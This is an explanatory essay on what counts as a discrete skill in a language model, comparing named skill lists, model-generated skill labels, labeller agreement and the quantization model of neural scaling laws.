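# What Counts as a Discrete Skill in a Language Model

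## What a list of skills has to settle

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. After training on a very large body of writing, the same network can translate a letter, add up a bill or write a computer program. People usually describe this range in terms of skills, saying that a model can do arithmetic, cannot play chess, or can combine a knowledge of law with a knowledge of French. Researchers do not agree on what makes something one skill. Some treat addition as a single skill, others count carrying a one separately from adding two digits, and others work with units that have no everyday name.

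A *skill inventory* is a list of the skills that a model could have, with a rule for telling them apart. Whoever writes one has to decide what kind of thing to count, when two performances show the same skill, how finely to divide behaviour, and when a model counts as having a skill. Many people make these decisions without saying so. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about test scores. They argue that a score is evidence of a capability only if one already has a theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators leave their theory unstated.

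### Terms from training

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *loss*, or penalty for a poor prediction, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so one bad prediction can add more to the average than dozens of good ones.

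*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network computes. For any one example, the *gradient* gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and training consists of many small steps in these directions. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. They vary from text to text, while a finished model's parameters stay the same. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at some point during training. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out what a model learned and when.

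A *scaling law* describes how the average loss falls as developers add parameters, data or training steps. The loss falls smoothly, following a power law. If the exponent were 0.1, each tenfold increase would cut the loss by about a fifth. *Emergence* is a sharp rise in measured ability at some scale or point in training, after little or no visible progress. Researchers dispute how much of it comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

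*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" in a different sense, to mean a set of instruction files, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) loads to carry out a particular kind of task.

### What kind of thing the list counts

A list of skills has to settle how many skills it takes to answer a request like "Pens cost 17 cents each; write the price of three in words." The right answer is "fifty-one".

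Someone who counts behaviours would look at what a person has to do to answer the pens question, and would probably list two skills, multiplying and writing a number in words. The question is then a *composite task*, one that needs two or more *component skills* together. Jo and Wilson describe a formal version of this approach from educational testing, the cognitive diagnostic model, which consists of a table showing which skills each question requires and a rule for combining them. Their example is 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. Under an AND rule, a test-taker needs every skill listed for the question. An OR rule applies when there are several ways to reach the answer, so any one of the skills is enough. The pens question combines both rules, because a model can get to 51 by multiplying 17 by 3 or by adding 17 three times, but has to put the result into words either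 way. The list now has three skills, and each solution uses two of them.

Counting mechanisms means looking for the computations inside the network that produce the answer, and these need not match the steps on paper. The network may have stored 3 × 17 = 51 as a fact, like the capital of Peru, instead of multiplying. We may also need to analyze each token separately rather than the question as a whole. If the model writes "fifty", then a hyphen, then "one", the word "fifty" depends on the tens digit of the product, which includes the 2 carried over from 3 × 7 = 21. The hyphen depends only on how English spells such numbers, and "one" depends on the last digit but not on the carry. Michaud and colleagues, who proposed the best-known account of this kind, call the indivisible pieces of knowledge or computation *quanta*. We would have to investigate a model to learn how many quanta it uses for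 the pens question, and the number could differ between two models that both answer "fifty-one".

A third approach groups examples and treats each group as a skill, without deciding beforehand what the groups are about. Examples might be grouped because they produce similar gradients or similar activations, or because the model does equally well on them. If the researcher sorts whole questions, the pens question falls into one group, perhaps with other short sums about prices. Sorting tokens instead could split its answer across three groups, with the hyphen in the same group as the hyphens in "twenty-two" and "ninety-nine". The number of skills depends on what the researcher sorts and how many groups the sorting method produces.

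Counting dimensions of scores gives a different type of answer. In the tradition that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on, a capability is a property of a system that nobody observes directly but that explains and predicts success across tasks, and having more of it always helps. On this view, a question has a level of demand on each of several scales rather than a list of parts, and a model succeeds when its own levels are high enough. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a system with 18 such scales, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. The pens question and a proof in number theory can both be rated on all 18, but at different levels, and the pens question presumably demands little on most of them.

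So the request involves two skills, or three, or an unknown number of quanta, or membership of one group, or a position on 18 scales. These answers measure different things, which matters when someone draws a conclusion from them. A researcher who counts behaviours will take "fifty-one" as a sign that the model combined two skills. If the model had stored the product, a researcher who counts mechanisms would find a fact and a spelling habit, but no multiplication for the model to combine with another skill.

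### When two performances show the same skill

A model that answers the pens question correctly may fail on "What is 3 × 17?" or succeed when the pens are replaced with eggs. Deciding whether these results reflect one skill or several requires a rule for when two questions test the same skill. One crude rule is to treat each benchmark, a fixed set of scored test questions, as testing one skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) rejects this rule because the questions within a benchmark differ too much. It also rejects inferring a capability from a single result, since a model can fail an item because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer. It proposes dividing test items into "capability slices", groups that share similar conditions, and defines a capability as the model's consistent pattern of behaviour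 over one or more slices.

Someone still has to choose the conditions that define the slices, and that choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has a skill. Suppose a test has 100 small multiplications, 50 asking for the answer in digits and 50 in words, and a model gets 45 of the first set and 15 of the second right. Grouping the items by operation gives one skill, multiplication, at 60 per cent. Grouping them by operation and answer format gives two skills, one at 90 per cent and the other at 30. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, the model can multiply under the first grouping. Under the second, it can multiply when answering in digits but not in words, and its trouble with words may have nothing to do with multiplication.

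### How fine the grain is

The *grain* of an inventory is how finely it divides behaviour. At a coarse grain, the pens question needs one skill, everyday arithmetic. At a fine grain, it needs at least six: seeing that a price and a quantity call for multiplication, recalling that 3 × 7 is 21, carrying the 2, working out that 3 × 1 + 2 is 5, writing five tens as "fifty", and joining "one" to it with a hyphen. Neither list is wrong, but they give different histories of the same training run. If a model cannot carry at one checkpoint but can at a later one, this counts as an improvement in an old skill on the coarse list and as a new skill on the fine list.

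Dividing skills into smaller ones has no obvious stopping point. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) needed one in *SkVM* to adapt agent skill files to models of different strength. They described what the files demand of a model in terms of "primitive capabilities", which they defined as indivisible. With the help of a language model, they analysed 50 representative files and identified 19 of these capabilities. When they checked the 19 against 15,063 files, some demands did not fit, so they expanded the catalogue to 26. One of the 26 is writing shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), which has three levels of proficiency, from listing a directory, through loops, to complex pipelines. Another cataloguer could have counted these levels as three separate primitives. Chen and colleagues wanted units broad enough to recur across many files, to keep the catalogue small and limit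 the work of adaptation. That is a good reason for their purpose, but it does not show that a model learns shell commands as one thing.

### When a model has the skill

The last decision is the *possession criterion*, the rule for deciding whether a model has a skill, which is usually a threshold on accuracy. If a model answers 40, 62 and 81 per cent of a set of questions correctly at three successive checkpoints, it first counts as having the skill at the second checkpoint with a threshold of 60 per cent, and at the third with a threshold of 80 per cent.

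Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how many tasks they solve and how reliably they solve them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. It could reach a pass rate of 60 per cent by solving six tasks on every attempt and the other four never, or by solving six tasks three times each and three more twice each. If a task counts only when the model solves it on every attempt, the model gets credit for six tasks in the first case and none in the second. If one success is enough, it gets credit for six and nine.

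*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) handles the middle ground with two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is below the lower threshold, which is vanishingly small, the task is out of the model's reach. If it is above the higher one, the model can do the task reliably, and the tasks in between form the frontier of its learning. The cognitive diagnostic model keeps mastery all-or-nothing and puts the uncertainty in the answers. A language model that has the skills sometimes slips, and one that lacks them sometimes guesses right. With a slip rate of 10 per cent and a guess rate of 20 per cent, one correct answer is 4.5 times as likely from a language model with the skills as from one without them, and three correct answers out of three are about 91 times as likely if errors are independent. Jo and Wilson point out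 that the errors of AI systems often are not independent, because rewording or reformatting a question shifts performance systematically, so three near-copies of the pens question give much weaker evidence than three separate tests.

All of these rules treat success as the evidence and set how much of it is enough. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also ask what causes the success. They start from a definition they think most practitioners hold without stating it, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. The definition rightly allows for a model that does badly only because it was prompted badly, but it also counts successes that are coincidences. For example, a model told to output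 57 whatever the input will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. In a real case, the language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its scores fell once researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail.

Harding and Sharadin's remedy comes from the philosophy of human ability. In their summary, a model has a capability when it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". A model tries to do X, in this sense, when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, and this requires no will or intention. In their test for trying, the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when the input changes in other ways. With pens at 18 cents the answer should become "fifty-four", and with pencils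 in place of pens it should remain "fifty-one". The evaluator discards the outputs that fail, counts successes among the rest, and repeats the procedure under several sets of conditions. If the model succeeds reliably under any one of them, it has the capability. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore leave the capability in place, since it makes the model try less often without making it worse when it does try.

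Any such verdict holds for a particular model under stated conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators to record the model's version, whether its developers trained it further for some purpose, and the settings, tools and number of tokens it had to work with.

The test also assumes that the list of skills is already settled. Whether replacing "17 cents" with "seventeen cents" matters depends on whether reading number words is part of the skill being tested or a separate skill. The definition of having a skill cannot answer this question, because it only covers how to check for a skill already on the list.

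A more familiar objection, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised against accounts of human ability in 1968, concerns the word "if". A man with a pathological horror of red sweets would succeed in taking one from a bowl if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin recognize that their account has the same problem. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest an amendment, which requires that some action be practically available to the model and that the model would do X if it tried that action. For a model that produces only text, they measure availability by the probability of the strings that would amount to the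 action, but someone still has to decide how low that probability must be before the action no longer counts as available.

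## Skills as competences that people name

Most lists of skills use names that long predate language models, such as long division, metaphor or planning. Such a list counts behaviours without specifying the mechanisms behind them. This has advantages, though it may seem like a weakness.

Anyone can understand such a list. A shopkeeper who sees that a model scored 60 per cent on percentages knows not to trust it with discounts, and a developer knows which training examples to look for. The entries also mean the same thing for every model, because they describe the questions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied one list of 100 named skills to 3,811 language models, using their answers to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. It compared 81 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The two versions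 differed clearly on 14 of the 100 skills. The further-trained version did better on 11 of those, mostly skills of following instructions, as one would hope.

The list also helped in choosing which model to ask. On 1,905 questions that Arda and colleagues had held back, the model with the best overall record answered 61.6 per cent correctly. Choosing a model for each question based on the models' estimated skills raised accuracy to 65.7 per cent.

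How much to trust results like these depends on how the list of skills was made. People used to name the skills, decide how finely to divide them and merge duplicates by hand, but they now leave much of this to models.

### Choosing from textbooks

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how well chatbots combine language skills. The initial list of skills came from textbooks on logic, commonsense reasoning, pragmatics (how context shapes what people mean) and theory of mind (working out what others think or feel), with literary devices added from Wikipedia. The paper kept only skills that appeared in Wikipedia, so that they would be in any current model's training data, and that had definitions an average college student could follow.

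They then removed skills that did not suit the test. Pied piping, in which a question word moves to the front of a sentence together with its noun, as in "Which house did she buy?", is so common in English that a model would produce it by accident. Situational irony, as when a fire station burns down, does not combine well with other skills. Some skills were too specialised, and others were hard even for a human grader to spot. This left 101 skills, each with a definition and an example. They later dropped another 17 that appeared so often in a large collection of training text that they made the test easier.

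Yu and colleagues largely divided the skills in this list as finely as the textbooks do, with adjustments based on their own judgement. They describe no procedure for merging duplicates, and some overlap remains. Two of the ten skills in the random sample they published are not independent. The statistical syllogism argues from something true of most cases to a particular case. The fallacy of accident, by their definition, occurs in a statistical syllogism when the speaker ignores an exception, so a text cannot show the fallacy without also containing the syllogism. They kept the other 91 skills secret to stop developers from training for the test, so outsiders cannot count such pairs across the whole list. There is also no figure for agreement on the list, because drawing it up did not involve several people labelling the same material.

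Removing skills that combine badly made sense for a test of combination, but it makes the list a poor sample for judging how easily skills in general combine. Arora and Goyal's theory of how complex skills emerge, which helped to inspire the test, takes a list of basic skills as given.

### Starting from psychology

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (July 2026) is a much more systematic attempt, which divides what language models might do into 14 domains and 91 subskills. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) first collected capabilities that recur in textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched an academic database for influential theories and tests from the preceding 50 years, and the team used these to sharpen the definitions and propose subskills. Next they kept, merged or dropped candidates according to their distinctness,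 function and relevance to language models. Finally, they rewrote the definitions to refer to behaviour that an observer could check.

This process removed fine motor control and split language into two domains, one for the meaning of words and sentences and one for meaning that depends on context, such as hints, irony and politeness. Cultural competence and moral reasoning became separate domains because people now use models in settings where norms matter.

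The authors also arranged the domains in three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom, reasoning, theory of mind and three others are in the middle, and the top layer includes planning and moral reasoning. They based the placement on how early a capability develops in people and whether other capabilities draw on it, and gave the second criterion more weight when the two conflicted.

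The authors drew on the literature to decide how finely to divide each domain, and the number of subskills varies a good deal. Attention and moral reasoning have three each, while planning and social reasoning have 14 each. The pens question does not clearly fit any subskill. The five reasoning subskills are deductive, inductive, probabilistic, causal and analogical reasoning, and none of them is arithmetic. The authors used their judgement to merge related concepts, and they accept that the domains overlap. For example, theory of mind includes taking another person's perspective, and social reasoning includes inferring it.

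To show how the list could be used, Fang and colleagues labelled research papers with it. They screened 31,505 papers from four conferences held between 2023 and 2025 and kept 15,934 about language models. Three models from different developers read every paper independently. Each model assigned domains, marked whether the paper studied a domain directly or only touched on it, and picked subskills. A domain was kept only if at least two models assigned it. If the three disagreed too much, a fourth model read the paper and their labels and decided. This happened with 8,583 papers, or 27 per cent of those screened.

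As a check, two experts in cognitive science independently reviewed 50 papers. Agreement between raters on the domains was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for broad categories such as reasoning and memory, but the paper reports no corresponding figure for the 91 subskills.

The most common subskill in a domain appeared in a median of 97.9 per cent of that domain's papers. Of the 722 papers that studied attention directly, 99.3 per cent were labelled with selective attention, 21.9 per cent with sustained attention and 9.0 per cent with orienting attention. All 100 papers on moral reasoning dealt with moral judgement, but only 20 dealt with moral motivation and 11 with putting a judgement into action. Reasoning was more balanced, with deductive reasoning in 67.7 per cent of papers and inductive reasoning in 63.0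 per cent.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a domain can look well studied when most of the work concerns one part of it. This is probably right, though their labelling method may exaggerate the pattern. A domain needed two votes, but they pooled the subskills chosen by every model that had endorsed the domain, so a subskill could need only one. If three models each independently gave a subskill to 80 per cent of papers, the pooled labels would cover 99.2 per cent, while a subskill that each gave to 8 per cent would reach 22 per cent. Pooling therefore cannot explain away the gap between selective and sustained attention, but it could turn "most papers" into "nearly all papers". A subskill that applies to nearly every paper in its domain adds little to the domain's name, so in such domains the fine list works much like the coarse one.

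### Asking a model to name the skills

Experts can list 91 subskills, but naming the skills behind thousands of exam questions is slow and expensive. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 name the skills for two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

They first asked GPT-4 to give each training question one descriptive skill name. This produced about 500 names for some 7,000 questions in GSM8K, and about 5,000 names for 7,500 questions in MATH. The MATH names averaged only 1.5 questions each, so they were almost useless for finding other questions of the same kind. GPT-4 then grouped similar names and gave each group a new name, which reduced the lists to 22 names for GSM8K and 117 for MATH. Finally, it relabelled each training question with a name from the shorter list. For example, a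 question asking for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle was first labelled "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", and then "understanding of triangles".

Didolkar and colleagues tested whether the labels were useful by using them to choose worked examples. For each test question, GPT-4 picked a skill from the list and received solved problems with the same label before it answered. It got 53.9 per cent of MATH questions right, compared with 50.3 per cent when the examples came from the same broad topic, such as algebra, and 42.2 per cent with a standard fixed set of examples. On GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.3 per cent. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison with broad topics is still informative because it shows that finer labels were more useful.

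The experiment does not establish that the labels are GPT-4's own catalogue of the skills it applies, although the paper presents them that way. The labels also helped Mixtral, a weaker model from another developer, whose score on MATH rose from 26.1 per cent with examples chosen by topic to 28.4 per cent with examples chosen by skill. Because the labels work for a different model, they are more likely to describe the questions than anything particular to GPT-4.

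Here GPT-4 determined how broad each skill was, under instructions to reduce the number of names. But when the researchers reused the GSM8K labels on other collections of simple word problems, they went back to the longer list because the merged skills were too coarse.

The merging also left duplicates. The published list of 20 names for GSM8K includes both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", and both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations". Two further pairs differ only in word order or a missing "and", so the 20 names stand for at most 16 skills. The 117 skills for MATH are the sum of separate lists for seven topics, and some names, such as "polynomial skills", appear in more than one list. The pens question could reasonably be labelled "multiplication", "basic arithmetic" or "arithmetic operations". Since each question gets only one label, the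 skill of writing the answer in words would not be recorded. Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that many problems need secondary skills and leave multiple labels to later work.

Arda and colleagues built their list of 100 skills by asking GPT-4o mini to name every skill that each question requires. It named 2.9 skills per question on average, with 13,276 different names in all. A model cannot easily sort so many names, so the researchers grouped them mechanically. They converted each name into a list of numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers, and had a program merge the closest groups until a set number remained. They tried seven group counts between 50 and 500 and chose 100 as the best balance between a readable list and accurate predictions.

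That number affects which tasks count as composite. After merging, the average question needed 1.5 skills instead of 2.9, because several of its original skill names often ended up in the same group. If every question needs at least one skill, an average of 1.5 means that about half or more need exactly one. Many questions that were composite under the longer list therefore need only one skill under the shorter one.

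Arda and colleagues had a model rate the clarity of their 100 skills and of the 406 standards in the Common Core, the expert-written American framework for school mathematics. The skills scored 4.07, almost the same as the standards' 4.14. This suggests that the skills are clearly worded, but the ratings don't measure whether the labels are on the right questions.

### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually check whether labels are on the right questions by comparing labellers with each other. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Suppose two people agree on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no judgements. If each of them says yes half the time, chance would produce 50 agreements, and kappa is 0.80. If each says yes 90 times, chance would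 produce 82 agreements, and kappa is only 0.44. This makes it hard to compare kappas from studies with different proportions of "yes".

When people check the skill labels that models produce, they accept most of them. Arda and colleagues asked three annotators with engineering degrees to judge 780 pairs of a question and a skill, deciding whether each question required the skill. By majority vote, the annotators accepted 83.6 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.715. They did not look for skills that the model had missed.

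Education researchers call the small units of knowledge that a problem requires knowledge components. *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) compares components that a model generated for programming exercises with a list written by people. Annotators judged 93.2 per cent of the model's components relevant to their problems, against 92.5 per cent for the human list, and in 96 per cent of cases they found that the model's set covered the essentials at least as well as the human one. They also found 98.6 per cent of the model's components understandable. Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, was only 0.594 for that judgement, but a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa when nearly every answer is yes.

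Deciding whether a student's program uses each component correctly is harder. In *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026), two of the researchers labeled 80 programs this way and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86. Agreement between the humans and GPT-4o was 0.74, so the model was a somewhat less reliable judge than a second expert.

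Agreement was lower when two models had to choose between neighbouring categories. In *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, sorted 74 exam questions using identical instructions and chose the same category for 50 of them (67.6 per cent). One model put 40 questions into a category for elimination and negation, and the other agreed on 32 of these. They agreed on only 18 of the other 34 questions (53 per cent). The study had no human standard to show which model was right, and larger models might have agreed more often. But the disagreements were concentrated in a few adjacent categories, which suggests the boundaries between those categories were part of the problem.

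These figures mostly show how well labels fit once there is a list. Two labellers who start without one may write quite different lists, even if neither makes a mistake. Didolkar and colleagues had three models name the skill needed to count the ways of seating five Democrats and five Republicans around a circular table. Mixtral's label was "combinatorics", GPT-3.5's was "counting and probability" and GPT-4's was "circular permutation combinatorics". All three are defensible, but they would put the question into groups of very different sizes. The researchers compared the labellers by how much their labels improved accuracy, not by how often they matched. On MATH, GPT-3.5's list led to 51.9 per cent correct answers and GPT-4's to 53.8, so both lists were of some use. Mixtral failed at the merging step, putting all the skills into one group.

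### One list for every model

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) object to human definitions of skills because they are "often subjective, ad hoc, and overlapping" and sort the same material in the same way for every model. They looked for the main directions in which the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B varied across the same set of mathematics solutions. In both models, symbolic calculus was at one end of the strongest direction. At the other end was reasoning about graphs and similar discrete structures in Llama, and proofs about game strategies in Qwen. A human list would give both models the same categories and miss the difference. Kang and colleagues also report that choosing training data along such directions improved the models more than choosing it by human-named skills.

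Fang and colleagues describe a different kind of mismatch, in which models can do well on difficult, multi-step reasoning but still fail at counting, which people find elementary. Layers based on human development may therefore be a poor guide to what a model needs to learn first, and the researchers treat their own layers as hypotheses to test.

One can reply that the right list of skills depends on its purpose. Kang and colleagues make their case for people who want to change a particular model, and it helps those people to know how that model organizes its material. Someone choosing between two models needs a list that stays the same for both. Llama's contrast between calculus and graphs has no counterpart in Qwen, so a score on it cannot show which model is better. The shopkeeper wants to know which model gets prices right. She doesn't care whether a model has memorized the results of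 multiplications or calculates them, as long as it keeps working on new prices.

Arda and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They fitted their analysis five times from different random starting points, and the models' scores on each named skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. A rival method that describes each model by hundreds of unnamed dimensions gave correlations of about zero, and of 0.10 to 0.43 after the best possible alignment of the runs. Part of the stability of the named-skill scores comes from the design, because every run used the same table linking questions to skills, and a badly drawn table would also have given stable scores. The named skills also predicted results on new questions, which is stronger evidence. The rival method was slightly better at predicting individual answers, but the named skills gave more accurate estimates of the models'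 scores on each of the five benchmarks.

This reply answers the objection that named skills ignore how a given model works, but not the objection that they overlap, which matters just as much when comparing models. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on percentages and 60 on division, and model B scores 70 and 85. Averaged over the two skills, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If the list contains both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations", as the GSM8K list does, percentages count twice and A leads by 80 to 75.

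## Skills as indivisible units that a network either has or lacks

Whoever writes a list of skills, whether a person or a model, decides where one skill ends and the next begins, so the list can count a skill such as percentages twice. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that for many tasks these boundaries already exist, because a network learns in indivisible units. They called these units quanta, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks.

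If skills are indivisible units, or quanta, researchers don't have to choose how finely to divide abilities into skills, because the quanta determine that. They also don't have to choose an accuracy threshold, because a network has either learned a quantum or not. The drawback is that researchers have to find the quanta inside trained networks instead of writing the list of skills themselves.

### The hypothesis

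Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as networks grow while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They made three claims:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network has learned each one or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so a larger network simply gets further down the list.
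3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The *use frequency* of a quantum is the share of training tokens it helps predict. When a network learns a quantum, it suddenly gets better at predicting those tokens, but they are usually a tiny part of the text. The average loss over all tokens therefore hardly changes, and thousands of these small jumps look like a smooth curve.

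### From quanta to a scaling law

To derive the scaling law, number the quanta by use frequency, with the most common as number 1. Michaud and colleagues assume that quantum *k* helps with a share *p*(*k*) of all predictions, where

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

Here α is a positive number that determines how quickly the frequencies fall, and Z is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.4, predictions use quantum 10 about 1/25 as often as quantum 1, and quantum 100 about 1/630 as often.

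They also assume that every prediction is *monogenic*, which means that it depends on a single quantum. (A *polygenic* prediction depends on several. In the pens question, the word "fifty" would be polygenic if the network used separate quanta to multiply and to carry.) Suppose the average loss is *b* on predictions whose quantum the network lacks, and a smaller amount *a* on predictions whose quantum it has. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

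L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that use quanta beyond n)

That share is the sum of *p*(*k*) over every *k* greater than *n*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (αZ)

The loss approaches a floor of *a*, and the *excess loss* above that floor follows a power law in *n*. The exponent is α rather than α + 1 because the excess depends on the combined frequency of all the quanta the network has not yet learned, which falls more slowly than the frequency of individual quanta.

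The number of quanta depends on the network's resources. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, and the excess loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for a family of language models. At that value, ten times the parameters cuts the excess loss by about 17 per cent, and cutting the excess loss in half takes about 4,200 times the parameters.

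*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some fixed number of examples that use it. With *D* examples, about *D* × *p*(*k*) of them use quantum *k*, so the last quantum to reach the required number has a rank proportional to *D*^(1/(α+1)). Putting this rank into the formula for the loss gives an exponent of α/(α + 1) for data, which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. More data helps less than more parameters because much of the added text uses quanta that the network already has. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency.

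The table gives results for three values of α that come up in the experiments below. The last column is the share of predictions that depend on a quantum the network would still lack after learning a million quanta.

| α | Fall in excess loss from 10 times the parameters | Fall in excess loss from 10 times the data | Predictions still lacking their quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 17% | 16% | 30% |
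| 0.34 | 54% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 48% | 0.3% |

The derivation does not depend much on *a* and *b* being the same for every quantum. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which missing a rarer quantum raises the loss more on the samples that need it, and still got close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

The theory can also forecast the network size at which an ability appears. At α = 0.083, a quantum used in predictions a tenth as often as another would need a network about 8.4 times as large. A test that depended on quanta with close ranks, say 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100, would show a sudden improvement as networks grew. If the ranks were 1,000, 30,000 and 1,000,000, the improvement would be spread over a thousandfold increase in size. Whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly therefore depends on which quanta the test combines, even when the number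 of quanta is the same.

### A task built to fit the theory

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task in which they knew all the skills in advance. In a sparse parity problem, a network sees a string of bits (zeros and ones) and has to say whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. *Multitask sparse parity* combines many such problems. The researchers created 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions in a string of 100 bits, and added 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on to indicate the subtask. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest appeared about once in 17,000.

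The small networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped sharply. Each subtask also had a rough threshold for network size and another for the amount of data, below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. With some exceptions, the networks learned the common subtasks first. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly because the drops came at different points.

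This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers built the main ingredients into the task. They chose the power law in frequencies, and the sharp drops owe a lot to parity itself. A network that has found two of the three positions can do no better than guess, because the third bit decides the answer and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Few everyday skills are like this. For example, someone who knows half the rules of French spelling will spell many words correctly.

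The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly, even though the researchers had set every subtask's frequency themselves. The time to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1, so networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, compared with a predicted 0.29. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35.

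When the researchers varied α, the exponent for parameters came out below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small. The researchers suspect this happened because they measured each network when its test loss was lowest, before it had learned all the subtasks it would eventually learn. When they included the subtasks learned later, the number of subtasks learned grew with data roughly as predicted. A researcher who has only a language model's loss curve and does not know its quanta should therefore be cautious about inferring the quanta's frequencies from an exponent.

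### The exponents of language models

The figure of 0.083 comes from Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. Michaud and colleagues fitted it to the six smaller models and left out the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, because its loss was off the trend. They also tried to identify individual quanta by grouping tokens that produced similar gradients in the smallest model.

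The exponent for parameters alone cannot test the theory, because α could have any positive value. A better test is whether the exponents for parameters and data are related as the theory requires. The best-known estimates come from the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Its formula for loss has a floor, a term that shrinks as parameters grow and a term that shrinks as data grows. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. With α = 0.34, the theory predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close to the fitted 0.28.

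Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the theory predicts 0.26 for data. It also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but the refitted one is larger. This removes what looked like good support for the theory but does not refute it, since the data exponents were also too high in multitask sparse parity, where the mechanism was at work. Michaud and colleagues had compared exponents from several earlier studies and concluded that the results were too messy to decide the matter.

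The exponents for Pythia (0.083) and Chinchilla (0.34) also differ greatly, but this may mostly reflect how researchers treat the floor. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to the average loss of the Pythia models, whereas the Chinchilla formula includes an estimated floor. Suppose a model's loss of 2.6 consists of a floor of 1.7 and an excess of 0.9 that falls with exponent 0.34 as the model grows. A model ten times as large would have a loss of about 2.11. Fitting a power law to 2.6 and 2.11 without subtracting the floor would give an exponent of 0.09.

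Under the theory, a network with a million quanta would lack the quantum it needed for 30 per cent of its predictions if α were 0.083, but for less than 1 per cent if α were 0.34 (see the table). In the first case, its main weakness would be the huge number of rare skills it had not learned. In the second, it would have nearly all the skills it needed, and most of its remaining loss would come from the floor.

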